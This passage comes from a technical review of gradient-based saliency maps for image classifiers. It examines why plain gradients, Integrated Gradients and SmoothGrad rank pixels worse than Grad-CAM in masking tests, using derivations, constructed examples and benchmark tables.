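All three gradient methods have lower ratios than Grad-CAM on both networks. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 to either side, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Grad-CAM. The activation distances suggest that gradient maps are less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, although a naive reading of the check would suggest the opposite.

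Zhang and McMillan leave these three methods out of their main table of ratios because the methods' insertion scores are so low before any feature maps are zeroed. This is sensible, since Integrated Gradients' score of 0.098 can't fall much further, and a ratio of two small numbers gives little evidence of whether the map is any good.

But the low ratios help to interpret the distances. Activations can end up far from their original values in two ways. The masked image may lead the network to the same class through other features, as happened with the unconstrained optimiser, or it may fail to excite the original features, so that the class probability falls too. Gradient masks look like the second case, because their insertion scores are low and the remaining class probability depends on the original features at least as much as it does for Grad-CAM. The large distances are therefore evidence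 that gradient masks lose the original computation, and there is little sign that they replace it with another one.

### Other networks and other laboratories

Besides these two older ReLU networks, Zhang and McMillan tested two newer designs. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with a smoother activation function and a different kind of normalization, they compared their own masks with Grad-CAM and RISE on 500 images. Grad-CAM reached a cosine of 0.728 and RISE 0.713. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches and has essentially no convolutional feature maps, they compared five published methods at the last attention layer and found cosines ranging only from 0.858 to 0.871. They did not test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad on either newer network, so whether those methods would fall behind there is an open question.

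The layer tables also lack confidence intervals. With thousands of images, sampling error probably doesn't threaten a gap of 0.2, but intervals would help readers judge how much to trust SmoothGrad's gap of 0.046 at the last block of VGG16. The tables don't include a random ranking of the pixels either. That row would show how far the activations move when a mask carries no information, and therefore whether Integrated Gradients is somewhat better than guessing or worse.

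No independent group appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer measurements. The closest work is *Poly-CAM*, which includes faithfulness curves for gradient, perturbation and class activation methods on the same two networks, using ImageNet's validation images. Those curves measure only the network's output, so they can corroborate at most the external half of the comparison. A replication would take little compute, since once the maps exist it needs only forward passes through two public networks. It could also vary the reference image, which matters because zeroing pixels often pushes an image outside the distribution the network was trained on. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* raises this problem for insertion and deletion scores in general.

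## The view that deep networks have noisy gradients

The simplest explanation for the gap between gradient masks and Grad-CAM masks is that the gradient is noisy. If the derivative fluctuates sharply between neighbouring pixels, the highest-ranked pixels are scattered over the image, and a mask that keeps only those leaves few intact patches for the network's small filters. When a mask keeps half the pixels at random, a given 3×3 patch stays intact with probability 1/512. This would fit the finding that gradient masks already do badly two convolutions above the pixels.

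In convolutional networks, such noise could come from the ReLUs, which make the gradient change abruptly when the image changes slightly, and from the downsampling layers, which pass gradients back unevenly.

### Why the gradient jumps

For any given image, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches, nothing nonlinear remains in the network. With two hidden layers, the class score is

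$$S_c(x)=W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3$$

where the $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and biases, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The gradient is the product $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$. It stays exactly the same for every small change to the image that leaves $D_1$ and $D_2$ alone.

When a unit switches on, its value starts from zero, so the score does not jump, but the gradient does because a 0 in one of the diagonal matrices becomes a 1 and brings in the weights on every open path through that unit. Suppose an image has two pixels and the score is $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.02 and the gradient is (2, −2). At (0.50, 0.51) the score is 0.03 and the gradient is (−3, 3). The images and their scores are almost identical, but both derivatives have changed sign.

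Max pooling behaves the same way, since it is linear until a different position in the square becomes the largest. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) gives the general form for networks built from such parts, in which the space of possible images divides into regions and the score within each region $\omega$ is $a_\omega\cdot x+b_\omega$. *SplineCam* (2023), a method for drawing these regions, treats them as convex and the network as continuous across their boundaries. VGG16 and ResNet50 both have this form, because convolution, average pooling and (after training) batch normalization are also linear, up to a constant. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, so even a faint change to an image is likely to switch some of them on or off.

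The gradient is noisy only if the slopes also differ a lot between neighbouring pieces. A curve drawn with thousands of short straight lines can look smooth if each line has nearly the same slope as the next.

### An extreme case

The following example is a constructed illustration, and nobody measured it on a trained network. Take the tent map

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

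for $x$ between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0. Now feed its output into a second copy. While $x$ runs from 0 to ½, the first tent's output covers the full range from 0 to 1, so the second copy draws a complete tent. It draws another, in reverse, while $x$ runs from ½ to 1. The result has four pieces with slopes of ±4. Every further copy doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness, so $L$ copies give $2^L$ pieces with slopes of $\pm2^L$, while the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

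At $L=10$ there are 1,024 pieces, each less than 0.001 wide, and the slope is +1024 on one side of a peak and −1024 on the other. If $x$ were the brightness of a pixel with 256 grey levels, moving up by one level would cross about four pieces. The derivative at one grey level would therefore not even indicate whether the score is higher or lower at the next.

Depth makes this many pieces possible. The ten layers contain only 20 ReLUs, and a single layer of 20 ReLUs could produce at most 21 linear pieces from one input variable. But a deep network can also have gentle slopes everywhere, and there is no obvious reason why training would make it resemble a tent map.

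### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with random weights, as they are at the start of training. Their simplest networks took one number as input, returned one number, and had 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, because units switch on or off one at a time as the input changes, and each switch changes the derivative by a small amount. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one input was of almost no use for predicting the derivative at the next.

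They also derived how fast the similarity disappears. The derivative is a sum over open paths through the network, meaning paths along which every unit is on, and each open path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients for two images depends on the share of open paths the images have in common. Suppose each image switches on half the units in each layer and a quarter of the units are on for both. Then each layer halves the share of the first image's open paths that are also open for the second, and after $L$ layers the correlation is $1/2^L$.

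ResNet50 has skip connections, which carry a block's input around its convolutions and add it to their output. These paths are open for every image. In a simplified network of this kind, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by $1+1$ and the covariance between two images' gradients by $1+\tfrac12$, so the correlation falls only to ¾ of its previous value. Batch normalization slows the decay much further, because it reduces the weight of each new layer relative to the sum of what came before.

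| Network with random weights | Correlation after $L$ layers | $L=10$ | $L=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | about $10^{-15}$ |
| Skip connections, no batch normalization | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | about $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Skip connections and batch normalization | roughly $1/\sqrt L$ | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The derivation covers fully connected networks. Balduzzi and colleagues built convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers and computed their gradients on batches of 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. As depth grew, the gradients came to resemble white noise much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them.

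This is the best theoretical support for the view that depth ruins gradients, but it doesn't apply directly to saliency maps. Researchers make saliency maps for trained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The correlation is also between gradients for different inputs, while a grainy map has values that differ between neighbouring pixels of a single image. A map can be grainy without any shattering. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its gradients never shatter, yet its weights may alternate wildly from pixel to pixel. Shattering is better evidence that a gradient map would change if the image were slightly altered than that the map is grainy.

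### How downsampling leaves a grid

The argument from downsampling applies directly to neighbouring positions. In the backward pass, max pooling sends the entire gradient for a 2×2 square to the position that had the largest value and nothing to the other three, whereas average pooling would send a quarter to each. In VGG16, at least three-quarters of the positions in each of the final 14×14 feature maps therefore receive zero gradient. The convolutions below spread the gradient out again, and then the next pooling layer sets most positions back to zero. The gradient passes through five pooling layers before it reaches the pixels.

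A strided convolution, which moves its filter two positions at a time, has a similar effect. Along a row, a 3×3 filter covers every second position twice and the others once. In two dimensions, the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 4, repeating across the grid, so some positions receive four times as many contributions as others because of their location.

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an even simpler example. They slide a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 in steps of two over a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1, and add up the outputs. The filter multiplies each pixel by exactly one weight, so a quarter of the pixels get a gradient of −1 and the rest get +1, although all the pixels are identical. With steps of one, it would multiply each pixel away from the edges by each of the four weights once, giving a gradient of 2.

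In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced these patterns through VGG16 and ResNet50V2, a later variant of ResNet50. They split the gradient at every layer into spatial frequencies, where high frequencies are rapid alternations between neighbouring positions. The share of high frequencies jumped wherever the gradient passed back through a max pooling layer. Part of the jump may come from the change in grid size, and they warn against comparing blocks with different grids. Comparing max pooling with average pooling is safer because the grids match, and high frequencies were much weaker with average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 had almost the same profile as a trained one, so the pattern comes mostly from the architecture.

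In the trained VGG16, however, the convolutions within each block smoothed the gradient again, so the gradient does not get noisier with every layer it passes through.

### Removing the grid

If the grid pattern were pure error, maps without it should be more faithful. Herdt and colleagues tested this on networks with strided convolutions, using maps computed in hidden layers and enlarged to the size of the image. They tried three repairs:

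- They replaced each strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them, which they trained to imitate the original.
- They left the network alone and changed only the backward pass, averaging four copies of the gradient shifted by zero or one position in each direction.
- They did the same averaging in the forward pass, which changes the network's predictions.

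All three made the maps smoother. For plain gradients, total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring positions) fell by 12.6%, 19.5% and 21.8% respectively. The trained replacement barely affected ResNet50's accuracy (76.05%, down from 76.15%), but averaging in the forward pass cut the accuracy of the smaller ResNet34 from 73.29% to 53.25%.

The effects on faithfulness were less encouraging. The figures below are averages over three networks trained on ImageNet. They are for DeepLift, a method related to the gradient that compares activations with those for a baseline image.

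| Repair | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained replacement | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged backward pass | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged forward pass | −7.0% | +44.2% |

The second repair is the most informative because it leaves the network that produces the scores unchanged. Smoothing that network's gradient hardly helped insertion and clearly hurt deletion, so the grid must have contained some correct information about which positions the network depends on most. Herdt and colleagues suggest that this is because strided convolutions make some positions count for more than others.

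Their example images also limit what the grid can explain. For ResNet34, the strong checkerboards appeared in maps from hidden layers, but the maps at the pixels looked smooth with or without a repair. Zhang and McMillan computed their gradient maps at the pixels.

### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 images and tested it on another 1,280. The table shows that difference before and after filtering. In the second column of scores, the masked pixels are filled with random noise instead of zeros.

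| Method | ResNet50, zeros | ResNet50, noise | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM, unfiltered | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.03 | – |

The first column is the strongest evidence in this section that high frequencies in the gradient do harm. Filtering closes most of the gap between the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and puts SmoothGrad ahead of Grad-CAM. The gain for plain gradients persists when the reference image changes, but the gains for the other two methods mostly disappear, and with noise as the reference, filtered SmoothGrad falls well short of Grad-CAM. On ConvNeXt, Integrated Gradients gets worse with filtering, which is odd because Muzellec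 and colleagues tuned the filter's cut-off on this same score.

Like the repairs to strided convolutions, filtering does not improve the deletion score. With the noise reference, it raises the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 and its deletion score from 0.08 to 0.09.

The filter can be very strong. In one example, the best cut-off for a method that multiplies the gradient by the input was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. That leaves fewer than 500 independent numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels, so the filtered map is nearly as coarse as a class activation map. Such a filter removes almost all the detail that people choose gradient maps for, so it's hard to describe it as just removing a fine grid.

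Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the score simply rewards smooth maps. They scored meaningless maps that contained either one smooth blob in a random place or the same pixels scattered over the image. The blobs did slightly worse, with a difference of −0.018 against 0.041, so smoothness alone does not earn a good score. But a random blob often misses the object, so smoothing could still help maps whose high values already lie in roughly the right area.

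However, in the same table, SquareGrad, which squares the gradients of noisy copies of the image before averaging them, scores 0.36 on ResNet50 with or without the filter. SmoothGrad averages the same kind of unfiltered gradients without squaring them and scores 0.23. The size of the gradient therefore seems to contain much of the information about where the important pixels are, and filtering is only one way to recover it.

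### Is it noise if it is correct?

Calling the high frequencies in the gradient noise suggests that they are errors. Muzellec and colleagues argue that they carry little information, because a filtered gradient predicts the score of a slightly changed image about as well as the full gradient does. How much this proves depends on how the image is changed. To predict the difference in score, each pixel's derivative is multiplied by the change in that pixel, and the results are added up. If the change is smooth, such as a slight brightening of the whole image, the rapidly alternating parts of the gradient cancel out in the sum, whether or not the network responds to high-frequency changes in the image.

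The network does seem to respond to $g_{\text{high}}$, the part of the gradient that the filter removes. For a small enough step $\delta$, adding $\delta g_{\text{high}}$ to the image raises the score by about $\delta\lVert g_{\text{high}}\rVert^2$, which is positive unless the filter removed nothing. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the function the network implements, so if that function is jagged, a correct gradient will look noisy.

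Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, develop this objection. They argue that, for data such as images in which neighbouring values are similar, a network that relies more on sharp transitions has more high frequencies in its gradient maps. To test this, they trained small convolutional networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU,

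$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z;\beta)=\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$$

which approaches the ordinary ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They summarized each map by its expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient's expected frequency was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a network with $\beta=0.9$, in units of $10^{-4}$. SmoothGrad only lowered the ReLU network's value to 0.286. Changing the function removed more of the graininess than averaging the gradients did, as one would expect if the graininess belongs to the function.

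The smoother networks also reached lower validation accuracy when trained to the end, which could mean that the sharp transitions help with classification. But the smoother networks were also harder to train, so the comparison doesn't show whether they do.

Mehrpanah and colleagues then measure faithfulness by how far a method's maps depart from the plain gradient, a distance called the explanation gap. The plain gradient is therefore perfectly faithful by definition. Grad-CAM has the largest gap of the methods they tried on ResNet50, at 0.130, compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.010 for Integrated Gradients. This reverses the ranking from the insertion test, but it can't count as evidence against that test, because it assumes the point in dispute. The version they compute is also crude, because it compares only the maps' expected frequencies. A map that highlighted the wrong corner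 of the image could have the same frequencies as one that highlighted the right corner.

Still, the basic objection to the noisy-gradient view seems right. In the tent map, a slope of +1024 is correct, but only for changes smaller than 0.001. Masking replaces a pixel's value altogether, which is usually a far larger change. A correct gradient can therefore rank pixels badly for a masking test. If so, the problem is that researchers apply the gradient over too large a distance, and the filter helps by discarding the parts that are valid only over tiny distances.

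### VGG16 against ResNet50

If shattering explains the gap, plain gradients should do better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, because ResNet50 has skip connections, but the other sources make this prediction less clear. The standard VGG16 has no batch normalization, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, units in deep layers tend to be on for all inputs or off for all inputs. Different images then share more open paths than the $1/2^L$ rule assumes. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments with trained networks, depth had little effect on the high frequencies in the gradient, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalization amplified them considerably. ResNet50 uses batch normalization, so its maps could well be noisier than VGG16's. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, since Balduzzi and colleagues compare gradients between images and Mehrpanah and colleagues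 compare positions within a map. Downsampling gives no clear prediction either. Both networks halve the grid five times, though VGG16 always uses max pooling and ResNet50 mostly uses strided convolutions.

In Zhang and McMillan's data, plain gradients do no better relative to Grad-CAM on ResNet50 than on VGG16. On the bird photographs, the plain gradient trails Grad-CAM in cosine similarity by about the same amount at the last measured layer of both networks. Its insertion score on ImageNet is 46% of Grad-CAM's on both networks, while on the birds it is 68% on VGG16 and 55% on ResNet50. Integrated Gradients falls less far behind on ResNet50, so the prediction isn't wrong for every method. The comparison can't isolate the effect of skip connections, because the networks also differ in depth, normalization, downsampling and classification head. A fairer test would train the same network with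 and without skip connections and repeat the activation measurements.

The differences among the gradient methods are a more serious problem for this view. On ResNet50, Mehrpanah and colleagues found expected frequencies of 0.263 for plain gradients, 0.253 for Integrated Gradients and 0.247 for SmoothGrad. If high frequencies were the main cause of poor masks, the three methods should perform about equally well, with plain gradients slightly behind. But in Zhang and McMillan's insertion test on the same architecture, SmoothGrad scores more than twice as high as Integrated Gradients, with plain gradients in between. Integrated Gradients produces slightly smoother maps than plain gradients but much worse masks, so something other than high frequencies must be making its masks worse.

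## The view that averaging gradients leaves errors or adds new ones

Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline image. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad have no such factor, so it could explain why Integrated Gradients produces worse masks. SmoothGrad only averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which removes only the errors that change from copy to copy. If this explanation is right, SmoothGrad should improve on the plain gradient without fully repairing it, while Integrated Gradients could do better or worse than the plain gradient, depending on how much harm the factor does.

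This roughly matches the order at the last layer in Zhang and McMillan's activation data, but the order is less clear in earlier layers. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients has a slightly higher cosine similarity than the plain gradient at the second block of VGG16 (0.416 against 0.407) and at the second stage of ResNet50 (0.597 against 0.591). At the last measured layer, its similarity is clearly lower than the plain gradient's on both networks.

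### Where completeness comes from

The main attraction of Integrated Gradients is completeness: the scores of all pixels add up to the difference in class score between the image and the baseline. To derive this, let $g(t)=S_c(x'+t(x-x'))$ be the class score at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the image. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

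Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, and integrating each term on the right gives $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but a straight path normally crosses only finitely many of them, so they don't affect the integral.

Completeness is a useful check on an implementation. If the total of the scores is far from the difference in class score, the sum of gradients probably has too few steps. But completeness is a single equation for 50,176 pixels, so it barely constrains their ranking, and masking tests use only the ranking.

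### How the image gets into the map

Each score is the product $(x_i-x'_i)\,\bar g_i$, where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the image and the baseline, and $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient at that pixel along the path. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of an edge might have brightness 0.1 and 0.9, on a scale from black (0) to white (1). If both have an average gradient of 0.5 and the baseline is black, their scores are 0.05 and 0.45. The map shows a sharp edge, although the network is equally sensitive to both pixels. A map can therefore trace the outline of a bird simply because the photograph contains that outline.

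Pixels of the baseline's colour score zero because they never change on the way from the baseline to the image. This is not a mistake in itself, but it becomes a problem when the masking test replaces pixels with a different colour. One example is a linear classifier with three pixels and a test that replaces pixels with mid-grey (0.5). The last column shows how much the class score falls when the test replaces each pixel.

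| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Score, black baseline | Score, grey baseline | Fall in class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel C matters most to the test, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ranks it last. Sorting pixels by the absolute size of the plain gradient ranks it first. A mismatched baseline can therefore make Integrated Gradients do worse than the plain gradient even in a linear model, which has no noise. With a grey baseline, Integrated Gradients is exactly right.

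Averaging over many baselines avoids having to choose a single one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) question the usual practice of weighting every baseline equally in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*. Averaging removes the guaranteed zero score for one particular colour, but the scores then describe changes from a mixture of starting images, which may still not match the reference image used in a masking test.

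### Gradients from the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients should help with saturation, which occurs when the class score gets close to its final value partway along the path and barely changes after that. In the earlier one-variable example, the method recovered a change that the plain gradient missed because the function was flat at the input.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much each part of the integration path contributes. They used 2,500 ImageNet validation images, a baseline of zeros and 200 steps. For each image, they split the integral at the point where the class score had made 90% of its total change. The part before the split gives an early map and the part after it gives a late map, and the two add up to the ordinary map.

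The late map is not small, even though by completeness its scores add up to only 10% of the change in class score. In the table, size means the square root of the sum of squared scores. The last three columns show the area between the curve for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and the curve for removing the highest-ranked first, so a larger area means a better ranking.

| Network | Path before the split | Size of late map ÷ early map | Area, early map | Area, late map | Area, ordinary map |
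|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

A large late map can have a small sum because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, suppose four pixels have early scores of 4, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 9, and late scores of 5, −5, 3 and −2, which add up to 1. The late map is about 1.5 times as large as the early one, but the class score hardly changes on the late part of the path. Adding the two maps gives 9, −2, 4 and −1, so the pixel that ranked second in the early map drops to last.

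Miglani and colleagues attribute the size of the late map to the length of the flat part, where individual gradients are smaller but more numerous. This explanation fits Inception-v3 but not VGG-19, where the two parts are almost equally long on average. The late gradients in VGG-19 may point in more similar directions and so cancel less when summed. The ratios are also averages over images, so a few images with a tiny early map could inflate them.

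The ordinary map resembles the late map more than the early one, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.73 on ResNet-50. Keeping only the early map enlarges the area between the curves by 10 to 17%, depending on the network. This is good evidence that saturated gradients worsen the ranking somewhat. The early map is also less sensitive to small random changes in the image.

However, saturation can't explain why Integrated Gradients does worse than the plain gradient. The plain gradient is taken at the end of the path, so if gradients from the flat part are bad, they should affect it more. The size of the effect doesn't fit this explanation either. In Zhang and McMillan's ImageNet results, the insertion score minus the deletion score measures something similar to this area. For Integrated Gradients to match the plain gradient, that difference would have to rise by 48% on ResNet50 and more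 than double on VGG16.

### Noise beside the path

The late map can be large because gradients can be large even where the score is flat along the path. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared the full gradient with the slope in the direction of the path and found that the gradient was larger by an order of magnitude. Most of the gradient therefore points sideways, towards images that the path never reaches. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that gradients at different points on the path tend to correlate, so these sideways parts accumulate instead of cancelling. They call the result noise because it gives high scores to pixels unrelated to the predicted class.

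The following two-pixel function is a constructed illustration of how this can go wrong:

$$S(x_1,x_2)=x_1+6\,x_2\,x_1(1-x_1)$$

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the image (1, 1). If $x_1=0$, the score is 0 whatever $x_2$ is, and if $x_1=1$, the score is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. A masking test that replaces pixels with their baseline values would therefore find that only $x_1$ matters. On the straight path both pixels equal $t$, and the integrals are

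$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1\big(1+6t(1-2t)\big)\,dt=0,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,dt=1$$

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the pixel that makes no difference, even though completeness holds, the baseline matches the reference, and the score isn't saturated. This happens because the straight path passes through half-bright images, which a masking test never uses. Masking leaves each pixel at either its original value or the reference value, whereas the straight path moves every pixel the same fraction of the way between those values.

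Guided Integrated Gradients also starts at the baseline but takes a different path to the image. At each step, it selects the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients from those that have not yet reached their final values (10% of them in the original implementation), and moves only the selected pixels towards the image. This is meant to move each pixel when the score is least sensitive to it, so that it accumulates as little unrelated gradient as possible. Completeness still holds because the chain rule applies along any path.

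In the example, the gradient at the baseline is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the method moves $x_2$ first. As long as $x_1=0$, the gradient for $x_2$ stays at 0, so $x_2$ receives no credit. Then $x_1$ moves from 0 to 1 and receives the full score of 1. The new path gives the same result as a masking test would.

The method is a greedy approximation, because finding the path with the least noise would require knowing the network's gradient everywhere. It also cannot compute its steps in parallel for a single image, because each step depends on the gradients at the previous one. More seriously, the path can stray far from the straight line and into images unlike any in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version that forces the path back to the straight line at fixed points, although this can force it through a noisy region.

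Later work keeps changing the path. *IG2* (2024) uses a less restricted path than the guided one and argues that this path therefore leaves the saturated region sooner. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the choice of path strongly affects the quality of the map. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) still names baselines and noisy gradients from saturated regions as the problems to solve.

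### SmoothGrad describes a smoothed network

SmoothGrad avoids both the baseline and the factor that multiplies by it. To see what it computes instead, define the smoothed class score as the average score over noisy copies of the image:

$$S_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For a network made of ReLUs and linear layers, the derivative of this average equals the average of the derivatives, so

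$$\nabla S_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right side is the expected value of a SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the plain gradient of a different function, the class score blurred over the space of images. Blurring the finished map would instead mix the scores of neighbouring pixels. The result requires signed gradients, because an implementation that takes absolute values before averaging estimates the average size of the gradient instead.

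Averaging more samples reduces the variance of a SmoothGrad score but doesn't change its expected value. If the derivative at one pixel has variance $v$ across noisy copies, the average of $n$ independent copies has variance $v/n$. For the earlier function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the SmoothGrad score at $x=2$ was about 0.16 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The derivative has a standard deviation of 0.37 across noisy copies, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.073 with 25 samples and 0.037 with 100. As the number of samples grows, the average converges to about 0.16, although the true slope at $x=2$ is 0.

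There is another way to write the same gradient, which helps to explain why SmoothGrad does comparatively well when a test masks many pixels:

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\,S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad's expected map is proportional to an average of the noise patterns, each weighted by the class score of the image with that noise. RISE averages random masks in the same way. So although SmoothGrad uses derivatives, its expected map depends on how the score responds to sizeable changes in the image. With a noise standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from black to white, a typical noisy copy is about as far from the original as an image with 36% of its pixels masked, if masking changes each affected colour value by 0.25 on average.

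SmoothGrad does not remove every fault. A strided convolution can give some positions more gradient than others because of where they lie in the grid. The same pattern then appears in every noisy copy, so averaging more samples will not remove it. This may be one reason SmoothGrad removed only part of the graininess in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments. The noisy copies also differ from masked images, since noise changes every pixel slightly while masking removes whole areas of the object.

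### Choosing the noise level

Suppose the score for a one-dimensional input $x$ is $x+0.01\sin(100\pi x)$, a steady rise with a ripple 0.01 high. The ripple is invisible on most plots, but it makes the slope swing between −2.14 and 4.14. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ keeps the steady slope of 1 and multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-(100\pi\sigma)^2/2}$, so the noise level controls how much of the ripple remains.

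| Noise standard deviation | Range of slopes |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.14 to 4.14 |
| 0.002 | −1.58 to 3.58 |
| 0.005 | 0.09 to 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

More noise helps here only because the ripple is unwanted. Smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.1 would also erase a wave ten times as long that might help the network recognize a bird. Heavy noise can also stop a real network from recognizing the object at all, and the gradients then provide little information about the original prediction. The best noise level is therefore a compromise that may differ between networks and images.

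Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove bounds on both sides of a related trade-off. Their upper bound on how much the map for a given image changes when one training example changes shrinks as the noise level grows. Their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient grows in proportion to the noise level. In one illustration, they trained networks on two separate halves of ImageNet, and the SmoothGrad maps agreed better across the two networks than the plain gradient maps did.

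They call the distance from the plain gradient the fidelity error. The name suits someone who wants the slope of the exact network, for instance to debug a misclassification. But like Mehrpanah and colleagues' explanation gap, this measure uses the plain gradient as the standard, so it doesn't show which map better predicts the effects of masking. In the masking results so far, moving away from the plain gradient mostly helped.

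### A benchmark of the repairs

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested many of these repairs on the same images in a 2026 workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They ran 11 methods on a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. For ImageNet, they sampled 5,000 validation images and scored only those that the network classified correctly. They used a baseline of zeros and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, and 25 noisy copies of each image with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 for SmoothGrad.

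The next table lists the insertion score and then the deletion score from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. ViT-Base is a transformer trained to classify images, and CLIP is one trained to match images with text.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients, random directions | 0.149 / 0.082 | 0.240 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.106 |
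| Integrated Gradients, deblurring path | 0.259 / 0.049 | 0.349 / 0.100 | 0.268 / 0.066 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 / 0.038 | 0.390 / 0.068 | 0.307 / 0.065 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| IG-IDGI | 0.377 / 0.063 | 0.406 / 0.111 | 0.295 / 0.062 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 / 0.058 | 0.493 / 0.150 | 0.397 / 0.068 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 |
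| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |

IG-IDGI keeps the straight path but discards part of the gradient at each step as noise. The deblurring path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

On ResNet-50, adding noise to the input improves the insertion score far more than changing the path does. Guided Integrated Gradients has a slightly lower insertion score than ordinary Integrated Gradients and a better deletion score. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that their guided method beat related ones in nearly every experiment, but here its insertion score is no closer to Grad-CAM's. Path noise is probably real, but the guided path isn't enough to fix it.

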